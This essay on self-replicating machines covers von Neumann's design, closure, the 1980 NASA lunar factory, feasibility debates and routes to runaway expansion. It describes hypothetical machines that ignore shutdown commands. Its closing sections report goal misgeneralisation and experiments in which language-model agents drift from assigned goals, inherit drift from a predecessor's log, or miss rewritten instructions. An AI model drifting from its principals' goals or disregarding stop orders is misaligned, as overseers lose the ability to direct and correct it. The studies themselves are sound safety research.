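# Self-replicating robots, goal drift and the risk of uncontrolled expansion

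## What is a self-replicating machine, and what is the runaway scenario?

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or group of machines that makes working copies of itself from materials it gathers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how such a machine could be organised. Engineers have since proposed replicators mainly for places where sending people is dangerous and expensive, such as the Moon and the asteroids. A small set of machines could in principle copy itself repeatedly until it grew into an industry far too heavy to launch from Earth. The worry is that this growth could become runaway replication, which is copying that continues after the builders want it to stop and that they can no longer halt by command.

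Suppose a mining company lands one replicator on a metal-rich asteroid. Its instructions are to copy itself until the fleet numbers 1,024 machines, which takes ten doublings, and then to stop copying and send metal home. Each machine has a counter that blocks further copying once the fleet reaches that size. In one machine, radiation corrupts the line of instructions that refers to the counter. That machine digs, smelts and assembles as before, but it never stops copying itself, and every copy carries the same corrupted line. Ten doublings later, there are about as many faulty machines as the company intended for the whole fleet. After another ten, they outnumber the sound machines by roughly a thousand to one. The company transmits a shutdown command, but the faulty machines, for whatever reason, do not act on it.

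The numbers in this story are invented, but the runaway scenario has the same structure. No machine in the story has become smarter or turned against anyone. A replicator can follow its instructions "without really understanding what it is doing", according to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the 1980 NASA summer study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982).

### Von Neumann's design

People have often thought machine reproduction logically impossible, and Freitas and Gilbreath collect the usual objections. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars will make an assembly line. Another is that self-copying leads to an infinite regress. A machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, but that description is part of the machine, so it must also include a description of itself, and so on.

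In a December 1949 lecture, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The lecture appears in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966. In a version from the year before, von Neumann had described eight kinds of part: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds and an organ that cuts. The choice of parts matters because reproduction is trivial if the parts are whole robots that lack only a fuse, while a designer who starts from single atoms gets stuck on the physics before reaching the question of organisation.

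The machine has three working units and a set of instructions:

- The constructor, A, takes the instructions for any machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the instructions as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes a set of instructions and turns it into two identical sets. It does not act on them.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order and separates the finished product from its parent.
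- The instructions, which von Neumann wrote as φ, describe how to build A, B and C.

One cycle of reproduction then runs as follows.

1. C starts B, which turns φ(A + B + C) into two copies.
2. C starts A, which reads one copy, builds a new A + B + C and consumes that copy.
3. C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts the two loose.

The result is an identical copy of the original (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). The three units can reproduce only in combination.

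The regress disappears because the machine uses its instructions in two ways. The constructor follows them, while the copier duplicates them without interpreting them, so they never need to contain a description of themselves. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann defined the constructor and copier to work for any machine before he gave them their own description. He thought the objection about cars and assembly lines held only below a certain size. Above some minimum number of parts, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so. He guessed that this minimum was in the millions but admitted that he had no good estimate.

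The population's growth rate depends on how many sets of instructions the copier makes. In the cycle above, the parent gives away its last set and cannot reproduce again, so only one machine can reproduce at a time and the population grows by one per cycle. Burks points out in a note that if the copier makes three sets, the parent keeps one. Both machines can then reproduce, and the population can double each cycle. The runaway scenario assumes machines of this second kind, as does every proposal to grow an industry from a small start.

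Living cells also separate instructions from machinery. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, Freeman Dyson (1972) compared the instructions to DNA and the machinery to protein, with software and hardware as the engineering equivalents.

### Which faults pass to the copies

If the asteroid miner bends its drill, the next machine still has a straight one, because the constructor builds from the instructions, not the parent's body. More serious damage, to the constructor, copier or controller, usually stops the machine from reproducing. Von Neumann called such a change lethal. Neither kind of damage is passed on, except when a damaged copier still runs but miscopies, because its errors enter the next generation's instructions.

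When an instruction changes, however, the constructor builds what the altered text specifies and the copier duplicates the alteration, so the change appears in both the offspring's body and the instructions it passes on. To show that the effect depends on where the change falls, von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which stands for anything the machine makes or does besides reproducing. If the error is in the description of A, B or C, the next generation will be sterile. If it is in the description of D, the offspring reproduce normally, and they and their descendants carry a modified unit, D′. He thought a random change would most likely be lethal, but that some changes would be heritable and leave reproduction unharmed.

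Von Neumann's machine has no stopping rule. If an engineer adds one, the scheme suggests that the danger is losing it through a random error. A counter that blocks further copies after 1,024, for example, is not needed for making copies, so it belongs with D, among the parts whose description can change without leaving the machine's descendants unable to reproduce. Most random errors would ruin a replicator, but losing the stopping rule is one of the few that would leave it fully able to copy itself. A designer could try to make the rule and the copying machinery depend on each other, though that takes deliberate effort. The argument shows that such a defect can occur and spread, but not how often it would.

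### Closure, seeds and limits

Von Neumann's container supplies ready-made girders and muscles, whereas an asteroid offers only rock and sunlight. Closure is the share of a replicator's own parts, materials and instructions that it can produce without outside supply. Freitas and Gilbreath test whether the system can make every kind of part it contains, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. Closing a gap means adding a machine, whose own parts must also be made. If each part requires fewer than one new part on average, the list of parts stays finite and full closure is possible in theory; otherwise, the list grows without end.

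Even a replicator with complete closure needs ore, energy and information from outside, and can fail if they run short. It differs from other replicators only in managing these inputs without people.

The seed is the first set of machines delivered to a site, from which all later copies descend. The NASA study assumed a seed of 100 tons for its lunar factory. A vitamin part is a component the replicator cannot make and must be given, such as a computer chip. Leaving some vitamins in the design may save money. The study's team estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the chemical elements it needed. All three test cases passed 90% materials closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, but obtaining the last few percent meant processing ten to a thousand times more. The team concluded that importing the remaining 5 to 10% from Earth might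 well be cheaper. A builder who cares only about cost may therefore end up with a machine that depends on its owners. This helps safety but doesn't guarantee it, since the team also noted that full closure would be desirable or necessary for some uses.

A replication limit is any rule, counter, signal or missing supply meant to stop a replicator from copying itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that list several: dependence on an artificial fuel or vitamin not found in nature, dependence on a broadcast signal, and termination dates in the program. A counter or date works only if the machine carries out an instruction, which a defect can delete. A machine that lacks a chip it needs for copying can't copy itself, whatever its instructions, until someone delivers chips or the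 machine gains the ability to make them or do without them.

Goal drift is a change over time in what a machine, or a line of machines, in effect pursues. The machine need not have goals in any psychological sense. The fleet on the asteroid began as a means of getting metal. Once the faulty line dominates, the metal goes into more machines, and an observer who didn't know the fleet's history would conclude that it existed to multiply. Von Neumann's step from D to D′ is about the simplest possible example. Goal drift is distinct from a lost limit, because a sound machine whose builders set the limit too high, or forgot to set one, can overrun a site without any drift.

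### From the lecture hall to the warning

Von Neumann was interested in logic, and he imagined a machine in a container of parts rather than on an asteroid. The idea reached a wider public in 1955, when John Kemeny described it in *Scientific American*. That same year Philip K. Dick published "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle cite as an early treatment of the runaway factory. In the story, automatic factories built for a war keep consuming the planet's minerals because the survivors cannot tell them the war is over. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole. Writers had voiced fears of machines multiplying out of control since the 1910s, but Dick's factories are closer than most to the scenario here because they do only what their builders set them up to do.

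Dyson brought replicators into the discussion of real engineering. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1970 he described three large replicator projects as thought experiments for the following century, one of them on Enceladus, a moon of Saturn. In a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972, he imagined a single "egg machine" that, with the right program, would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or launch spaceships. He said that wise use of the technology would end economic scarcity, but warned that unwise use "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster".

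Freitas and Merkle treat this as perhaps one of the earliest warnings by a scientist about unconstrained replicators. That seems a little generous, because Dyson didn't explain how the disaster would come about, and just before the warning he had assumed that the machines' programs "will remain always under human control". He was worried about people misusing obedient machines, and he didn't discuss machines that stop obeying in the lecture. His remedy depended largely on where replicators were kept. Earth might restrict them strictly, while the Moon, Mars and the asteroids would be their proper home, where they could live on sunlight and rock with no risk to the Earth's ecology. The asteroid scenario starts from a weakness in this remedy, which is that distance protects the Earth only as long as the machines stay where they are.

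The largest version of the idea is the von Neumann probe, a self-replicating spacecraft that travels to another star system, copies itself there and sends the copies onward. Robert Freitas worked on such a probe in 1980, and Frank Tipler and Carl Sagan soon disagreed about what the lack of visible probes implies about life elsewhere.

### What the scenario needs

Four conditions have to hold together before a stuck counter becomes runaway replication, and the questions that follow test them.

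1. **Closure.** The machines can make everything they need, or hold a large enough stock of vitamin parts to keep going for many generations.
2. **Accessible matter and energy.** The site offers enough usable ore and power, within reach of the machines, to feed continued growth.
3. **A failed limit.** Whatever was meant to stop the copying is missing, broken or badly set, and the defect leaves the ability to copy intact and passes to the offspring.
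4. **Failure of outside intervention.** The builders cannot switch the machines off, cut their supplies or destroy them before the population outgrows the means of doing so.

The runaway scenario ends early if any one of its conditions is missing. A fleet that can't make its own chips stops growing when its stock runs out, and a fleet on a small asteroid eventually runs out of material unless it can travel. If a defect also damages the constructor, the machine produces scrap instead of working copies. If the company notices a fault while it affects only three machines, it can repair them.

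The conditions are not equally hard to meet, however. The Foresight Institute's first development principle, as given by Freitas and Merkle, is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. This rule is sensible and probably not burdensome for a machine that makes medical devices inside a sealed plant. An asteroid miner breaks it by design, because it is meant to live off such an environment. Its builders would be trying to meet the second condition, and most of the first, from the start.

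## Can such machines be built today?

Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a working copy of itself from rock or soil. Engineers have published several designs for one, and laboratories have built machines that copy themselves from prefabricated parts. The laboratory machines differ from those designs in closure, the share of its own parts that a machine can make, and above all in the last few percent.

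### The lunar factory of 1980

In the NASA plan that Freitas and Gilbreath present, a 100-ton seed (tons are metric here and below) lands on the Moon and takes a year to unpack. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make basalt slabs, which form a platform 120 metres across. Mining robots dig a circular pit around it and haul the soil to a chemical plant, which separates the minerals and treats them with hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements. Casting machines and lasers turn these into parts, which assembly robots put together. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

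From then on the factory is supposed to produce its own mass in new machinery every year. Both the 100 tons and the one year were working assumptions. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and partly because some of the equipment could not shrink much further without a complete redesign. The figure also lay between earlier estimates for comparable factories. The team then estimated the mass of each subsystem and got a total of 63 to 146 tons, with a power requirement of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The assumed 100 tons falls within that range, but the team called its numbers crude estimates, and such a wide range is weak evidence that the factory would work.

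The 90 to 96% closure that some writers attribute to the design comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not replicate. Freitas and Merkle explain that the 1980 team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information, since people on Earth could direct some of the work. On paper, the team reached full materials closure by avoiding exotic elements. A factory built from the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product to obtain all of them. The team's design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product.

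The design even includes a plant for making computer chips. Freitas and Merkle put its mass at 7 tons, while the study's summary table lists 3 tons for electronics. Such a discrepancy is understandable in a ten-week study. But the chip plant is probably the hardest machine in the factory to build, and nobody had built one of either mass. The study still concluded that complete closure was "achievable in principle".

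The information requirement looks much easier to meet now than it did then. The team estimated that describing the whole seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Running the factory without people is a separate and harder problem.

### A probe that takes a thousand years to copy itself

The interstellar version came a few months earlier. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for a spacecraft that would fly past Barnard's star. He enlarged it so that it could stop on arrival and added a 443-ton seed. (The NASA study gives 433.) The fuelled ship would weigh 10.7 million tons, including about 10.1 million tons of fusion fuel.

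After a voyage of about fifty years, the ship lands its seed on a small moon of a planet like Jupiter. The seed takes 500 years to grow into a 346,000-ton factory, which takes another 500 years to build one new probe. Thirteen kinds of robot do the work. Some dig, refine metal or assemble parts, while others float in the planet's atmosphere like hot-air balloons and collect helium-3 and deuterium for fuel.

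Freitas assumed roughly a tenfold improvement in manufacturing technology and said that he was not offering blueprints. He scaled many of his figures from real or proposed equipment, including power shovels and an aluminium refinery, and overrode the results when they were unworkable. For example, he calculated a mass of only 111 kilograms for the seed's metalworking robots, but raised it to a ton because a working set could probably not be that small.

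On these figures the growing seed doubles in mass about every 52 years, compared with one year for the lunar factory. Freitas worked on both designs in 1980. The doubling times differ fifty-fold because the designers chose a timescale in each case and then asked what machinery would meet it, so neither figure measures how fast a replicator could work.

### Starting simple

Researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center later proposed building up to a complete factory instead of starting with one. Clark (2026) describes their paper, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, in *Import AI 480*. The researchers would send the Moon a "sub-replicating system", meaning machines that can make only some of their own parts, and increase that share over six generations. The first generation makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Plastics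 and rubbers come next, followed by a wider range of chemicals, advanced materials and large-scale production. Only the sixth generation makes all of its electronics locally. The researchers compare this to starting with the machines of the 1700s and working forward to those of the 2000s, and they think the process would take a few decades.

The baseline plan launches 41 tons in total. A slower version launches 12 tons, but its industry is about a hundred times smaller and its benefits arrive roughly eight years later. Clark estimates that SpaceX's Starship could deliver these masses for between $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion at list prices. This covers launches and refuelling in orbit but not the development of the machines, the source of most of the uncertainty. Still, launch mass seems a weaker objection than it was when the 1980 team was counting Apollo flights.

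Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, propose a small spacecraft that could copy about 70% of its own mass and would carry the microchips and other microelectronics for its descendants. They consider this partial replication feasible in the near term and present it as a step towards fuller replication.

A partial replicator can make only as many copies as its stock of vitamin parts allows. If each copy of a 100-ton factory needs 5 tons of them, a 100-ton shipment would supply twenty copies, and growing from one factory to 1,024 would take more than 5,000 tons. If the factory could make only 70% of its own mass, the same growth would take more than 30,000 tons.

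### The last few percent

Measuring closure by mass overstates how close a design is to full self-replication, because the parts that are hardest to make tend to be light. The 1980 study's examples of vitamin parts are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. A replicator that makes 95% of its own mass may be able to make frames, housings and furnaces but none of these parts.

A fully closed factory must also make all the tools that make its parts, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out, and the tools cause most of the difficulty. A ball bearing has few parts, but making one requires hard steel, a machine that can grind the steel very precisely and an instrument to check the result. The grinding machine also contains bearings. Chips are much harder to make. Marinko (2026) notes in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that a modern semiconductor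 plant depends on tens of thousands of specialised inputs.

Freitas's paper shows how easily a design can pass over this. He calculates that the probe's factory needs 29.7 tons of ordinary metalworking robots, using a proposed glass plant as his model. The robots that grow ultrapure crystals and make wafers for electronics handle very little material but are far more complex, so he assumes, without a separate calculation, that they also weigh 29.7 tons.

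Refined metals are often hard to supply because rock contains so little of them. Freitas's probe needs more aluminium than any other metal, and the factory can get enough of it from about 2 kilograms of ore a second. To get enough molybdenum, the factory must process 2,540 kilograms a second, because Freitas assumes that the moon's rock contains less than two parts per million. Molybdenum accounts for about two-thirds of all the ore. Freitas considered making it and eight other troublesome elements by bombarding more common ones with neutrons from fusion reactors. He gave up the idea because the power supply alone would weigh nearly seven times as much as the factory. A designer can use more common metals instead, as the lunar team did, but must then redesign every part that relied on the rare one.

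### A metallurgist's objections

Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and process engineering, thinks that discussions of replicating probes focus too much on propulsion and AI. He considers the hardest part to be mining local material and building a copy, a step that is usually covered in a single sentence.

His first objection is about concentrating the ore. On Earth, industry does this with gravity, water or air, none of which is available on an asteroid in any useful amount. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might work there, but nobody has demonstrated either in microgravity at industrial scale, and both perform poorly on fine, clinging dust. Smelting comes next, and it needs carbon or hydrogen to strip the oxygen from the ore, as well as a furnace lining that can take the heat. Another furnace has to make that lining. On an asteroid, the factory would also have to recycle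 nearly all its chemicals.

He then turns to the missing few percent and adds the example of insulation on electrical wire. Almost all of it is plastic, which on Earth comes from a petrochemical industry that relies on carbon concentrated by living things over hundreds of millions of years. His last objection is ageing. Engineers have almost no experience of machines that run for more than fifty years, but an interstellar probe might travel for tens of thousands.

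The objection about long voyages doesn't apply to an asteroid miner, and it applies only weakly to Freitas's fast probe. But wear at the site is a problem for both. Freitas allowed 154,000 tons of spare parts and repair shops to keep his 346,000-ton factory running for 500 years. He got that figure by extending the allowance for Daedalus, an unbuilt ship, from 50 years to 500.

Readers of Marinko's essay had some good replies about the bulk materials. Some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, which a magnet could pick out and which might not need a conventional furnace. Carbon-rich meteorites contain a few percent of organic matter, so the raw material for plastics may exist in space without any biology. These replies help much less with molybdenum or chips. One of the more optimistic readers called semiconductor manufacturing by far the biggest hurdle.

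The 1980 lunar design also addresses two of Marinko's examples. It insulates aluminium wire with spun basalt instead of plastic, and it makes its own heat-resistant moulds in a kiln. Marinko already objects that mineral insulation is brittle, heavy and hard to apply to fine wire. More importantly, the published diagrams show which process feeds which, but he wants a flowsheet that works through the chemistry and losses of each step. He says he knows of no such study for closing the furnace loop from raw soil.

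He makes one factual mistake, saying that the NASA study assumed 90 to 96% closure. The team had a harder goal, which was to make everything, including the parts he thinks may be impossible to make at that scale, so correcting the mistake probably strengthens his case.

### Ellery's case for feasibility

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, takes nearly the opposite view in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). His group has 3D-printed electric motors. He argues that every star system should have the necessary materials, and that his group has identified a way to print neural-network circuitry from a similar range of materials. A machine that could print both motors and control circuits could print most of what a robot needs, including the moving parts of another printer, and might not need a conventional chip plant.

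Ellery thinks modern methods would simplify Freitas's design as well. Printing could combine some of the work of making and assembling parts, and making parts only when needed could eliminate the warehouse. A probe that needed no propellant could do without the balloon factories and tankers.

This is a reasonable research programme, but "imminent" seems too strong. Printing a motor from asteroid rock is harder than printing one on Earth, and running a factory with printed circuits is a much bigger step than identifying a way to print them. Ellery also argues that if humans are about to build replicators, other technological species would have built them too, so the absence of their probes suggests there are no such species. That argument depends on replicators being close, which the engineering doesn't yet establish.

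Marinko agrees that physics permits self-replicating machines, but he and Ellery disagree about how small a self-sufficient industry can be. The human economy already makes all the kinds of machine it uses, as the 1980 study observed, but it has a planet's resources and billions of workers. The study said the minimum size of a self-sufficient economy was unknown, and it still is. Marinko suspects it is too large to launch, while Ellery expects 3D printing to shrink it to the size of a spacecraft's payload.

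For the near term, Marinko's argument is stronger, since nobody has joined Ellery's steps into a working chain. But his objection applies most strongly to a seed that must have full closure when it lands. The Kennedy plan's seed can be less capable because it can rely on Earth while it grows. Its builders would still have to solve every problem on Marinko's list eventually, but they could do so with a much larger industry and decades of help from Earth.

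### What laboratory machines have copied

Lionel Penrose, Homer Jacobson and Harold Morowitz described simple replicating devices in the late 1950s. Freitas notes that such machines worked only in specialised, favourable surroundings. Some devices of this kind were simple enough to describe completely in 30 bits. Ellery mentions a 2002 experiment by Gregory Chirikjian that demonstrated part of the self-assembly of a replicating lunar rover.

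In the best-known example, from 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built robots out of identical cubes that could swivel and grip one another with electromagnets. A stack of four cubes picked up more cubes and built another stack of four in a few minutes, and the copy could do the same. The researchers supplied the cubes complete with motors and electronics and placed them within the robot's reach, so the robot only had to arrange them.

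RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, developed 3D printers that make many of their own plastic parts, unlike the Cornell robot, which could assemble parts but not make them. People supply the plastic, motors, metal rods and circuit boards, and a person has to assemble the new printer.

In 2025 a group at Columbia University that included Lipson published work on "robot metabolism". Its robots consist of bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnetic connectors at their ends. Groups of bars joined into larger shapes, and one robot improved its movement by adding another bar as a kind of walking stick. Freitas and Zachary (1981) define replication as the complete manufacture of a copy and growth as an increase in a machine's own mass. By these definitions, the Columbia robots grew, using finished bars that already contained motors and electronics.

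None of these experiments tests the whole process of turning ore into a machine. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) reports that several studies for NASA's advanced-concepts programme found that at least a rudimentary self-replicating machine is feasible. It adds that a useful one would need considerable computing power and highly sophisticated manufacturing. A probe would also have to adapt its design to whatever materials it found, which none of the laboratory machines had to do.

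### Robots that build robots in 2026

Elon Musk has described Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, as a future von Neumann machine, and has talked about building factories on the Moon. Robots that help build robots would not be new. Freitas and Zachary reported in 1981 that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc had announced a plant the previous September where industrial robots, supervised by about 100 people, would make other industrial robots. Such a plant can have very few people in it and still depend on outside suppliers for its steel and chips.

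Freitas and Gilbreath pointed out that people could live in a lunar factory and help it to reproduce, because an economy of machines and people can also copy itself. Musk's claim is more interesting if read as saying that a sufficiently capable humanoid could take the place of those people. Engineers would then not have to automate every machine separately, and the robots could use existing tools. That would be a real advance on the 1980 design, which needed specialized robots for paving, mining and assembly.

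It is unclear whether robots have the necessary dexterity. Clark describes a sensor glove Meta's researchers developed to record how human hands handle objects, because cameras often lose sight of the fingers at important moments. Researchers evidently still need better data on fine handwork, a skill robots would need for much of the assembly and repair in a remote factory.

Even robots with excellent hands would still need a supply of parts. An Optimus that assembled another Optimus from a crate of parts would be doing what the Cornell cubes did, although the task would be far harder. The runaway scenario requires robots that can also make the motors, bearings, batteries and chips from local rock, along with the equipment for making them, and no company has demonstrated this.

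## How could a mining or exploration machine come to expand without limit?

Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, raised this possibility in a March 1982 letter, one of the replies to Frank Tipler published in Physics Today under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Tipler had argued that any advanced civilisation would fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes, and that since nobody has seen one, no such civilisation exists. Benford replied that a wise civilisation would think hard before launching them. No template guarantees a perfect copy, he wrote, so the machines would mutate as living things do, and cosmic rays would cause further changes. The machines "could malfunction and change their motivations". They might then compete with their makers for the raw materials of other solar systems, or one might return home with a plan to destroy the planet's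 biosphere.

A machine is more likely to become a competitor to its builders than to attack them. A random error can delete a check or alter a number, but it is very unlikely to produce the many coordinated changes needed for a working plan to find the home planet and attack it. To become a competitor, a machine only has to keep doing its job after its builders want it to stop, which could happen without any change in its "motivations".

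In another letter in the same issue, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj instead described the failure of a restraint. A replicator must recognise its own kind to avoid mining them, because a finished machine is a richer source of materials than rock. The Nadjs expected this recognition to fail sooner or later, after which the machines would consume one another. They offered this as a reason why the galaxy might contain civilisations but no visible probes. The machines in their letter still gather materials to copy themselves, and have lost only the rule against taking those materials from each other.

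The letters mix faults that have different causes. A machine could come to expand without limit in at least five ways, and in three of them its goal never changes.

| Route | Does the goal change? | Do the copies share the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| An error corrupts the stored instructions | Sometimes | Yes, if copying still works |
| The replication limit fails | No | Only if the fault is in the instructions or the design |
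| The builders never set a working upper bound | No | Yes |
| Nobody is left to give the stop order | No | Yes |
| Learning changes what the machine pursues | Yes | Only if parents pass on what they learned |

### Corrupted instructions

The asteroid miner with the stuck counter expanded in this way. An error can also leave the counter working but change the limit it counts to. Suppose the machine stores its limit of 1,024 as a 32-digit binary number, which is a single 1 and 31 zeros. If a cosmic ray flips the 1, the limit drops to zero and copying stops. Flipping any one of the zeros raises the limit, and 21 of those 31 flips at least triple it. Flipping either of the first two digits would set the limit above a billion, and the working counter would stop the copying only when it reached that number.

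The odds of such an error depend on how the designer stores the number, and ordinary error-checking would catch a single flipped digit. But the example shows how small a change is enough to allow expansion without limit. Whether machines that inherit such an error would take over or die out depends on how variants compete over generations.

### A limit that fails while the goal stays the same

Suppose each miner sends out a short radio signal every hour. Before starting a copy, it listens for a day and counts the other machines it can hear. If it hears fewer than 63, it builds a copy. Otherwise it mines. This rule needs no central count and no contact with Earth. The first miner hears no others and copies itself. Both miners then copy themselves, and after six doublings there are 64. Each of them hears 63 others, so the copying stops.

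Then one miner's receiver burns out. The miner counts zero neighbours, so it builds a copy, just as the first miner did on the empty asteroid. When the copy is finished, it counts again, still gets zero and builds another. Its program is identical to the original, and its goal is still a settlement of 64 machines.

How serious this gets depends on where the fault lies. A burnt-out receiver, like a bent drill, isn't passed on to the machine's copies. Their receivers work, so they detect the many other machines and start mining instead of copying themselves. The faulty miner therefore adds only one machine per copying cycle, which is too slow to be more than a nuisance.

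The new machines' receivers can burn out too. If 1% of working receivers fail in each copying cycle and nothing else wears out, the population eventually grows by about 9.5% per cycle, doubling every seven or eight cycles. The settlement of 64 would reach roughly 3,200 after fifty cycles, even though no parent passed a fault to its offspring. Growth is much faster if the error is in the plans for the receiver, because every copy then has a faulty receiver from the start. A single miner with this error and its descendants would number 1,024 after ten cycles. A solar storm that knocked out all the receivers at once would start the whole settlement copying again.

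The rule is flawed because it lets the machine copy itself when it receives no signal. Requiring a signal before each copy would be safer, because a missing signal would then prevent copying. However, better limits have problems of their own.

### No working upper bound

A limit on how many copies each machine can make can still leave the total population unlimited. Suppose the builders allow each machine to make two copies and then disable its ability to make more. Even if every machine works as specified, the first makes two copies, those two make four, and by the twentieth generation there are more than two million machines. With a limit of one copy each, the population would grow by only one machine per generation.

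Production targets can have the same effect. A fleet required to deliver 1,000 tons of metal a year will need more machines as the best ore runs out, and still more as the remaining ore gets poorer. Unless its instructions specify when to abandon the target, the fleet will keep growing to meet it.

An exploration machine may expand without limit by design, without any defect. Tipler's probes fill the galaxy because each one sends copies to further stars, and Benford remarked that the argument depends on "the awesome power of unlimited doubling". Benford thought a prudent society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), which would limit the expansion if the machines stayed within that range.

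### Nobody left to give the stop order

A stop order works only if someone sends it, the communication link works and the machine accepts the sender's authority. A mining company might go bankrupt, stop paying for its antenna or lose the codes that prove its orders are genuine. The machines would then keep following their last valid instructions, without any malfunction.

The problem is much worse for interstellar probes. Freitas's probe would need over a thousand years to travel and copy itself, so anyone planning to halt the next generation would have to keep an organisation going that long. Benford saw no evidence of humans pursuing research goals on that scale. He meant this as a reason to doubt that anyone would launch such probes, but it also makes it doubtful that anyone would still be managing them.

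### Learning the wrong goal

Everything described so far could happen to a machine with a fixed program. A mining machine that learns can also come to pursue a goal its builders didn't intend.

Engineers might train a mining controller in simulation and reward it for delivering metal. If more miners meant more metal on every simulated asteroid, a controller that pursued metal and one that pursued miners would earn the same reward, so training would favor neither. The difference would appear only at the real site, where the second controller would keep building miners after extra ones stopped being useful.

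AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, when a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the goal its trainers intended does not. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with an agent trained on a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end, because it had learned a wrong goal that fitted all of its training.

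A miner that keeps learning after it lands has more chances to go wrong in this way. Its designers choose whether its copies inherit the resulting changes. They might have the miner install its own trained controller in each copy because that version is better at mining the local rock. Installing the factory version instead would confine the changes to the original miner.

### Experiments on goal drift

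There is no self-replicating miner to test, so the nearest evidence comes from language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose one action after another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four such agents the job of managing a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. They measured how much less of the budget went into shares that suited this goal than in an undisturbed run. For example, if the proportion fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

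In one test, agents traded for 30 rounds while receiving news articles and stakeholder emails supporting the opposite goal, but no orders to change. When given only a plain statement of their goal, agents meant to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those meant to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when agents were also told that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other.

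In another test, closer to the mining plan, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary means, then recognise when it had enough money and switch to cutting emissions. A self-replicating miner would similarly have to switch from multiplying to digging. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means as a permanent goal. Agents drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini, the weakest performer, drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs and drifted only slightly in the hardest conditions, where it failed to sell some of its old shares.

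Overall, the agents' more common fault was failing to undo earlier work. They often bought the right new shares but kept the wrong old ones. A mining fleet's controller would make a similar mistake if it started sending metal home but never cancelled the copying jobs already under way.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they instead filled the record with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests the agents were continuing the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

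Newer models do better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, now drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently stuck to the assigned goal. In the harder version, where a temporary goal lasted 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds.

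This result bears most directly on replicators. A parent machine might install a clean controller in its offspring but also give it the parent's operating log, so it could benefit from the parent's experience. If the controller behaved like these agents, the log alone could pass on the drift. But the effect depended heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect that the simpler task made recovery easier.

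Menon and colleagues also ran a test relevant to stop orders. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its standing instructions to require lower emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The agents that kept the old goal may simply have missed the change, but a fleet that missed a stop order would also keep running.

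Agents also drift more readily towards some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule to follow across 12 programming tasks, in which the existing code contained comments opposing the rule. They ran each condition ten times. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task, but it rarely broke the opposite rule. The agents were generally more likely to abandon a rule that conflicted with values they already held strongly, such as security and privacy, although Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure.

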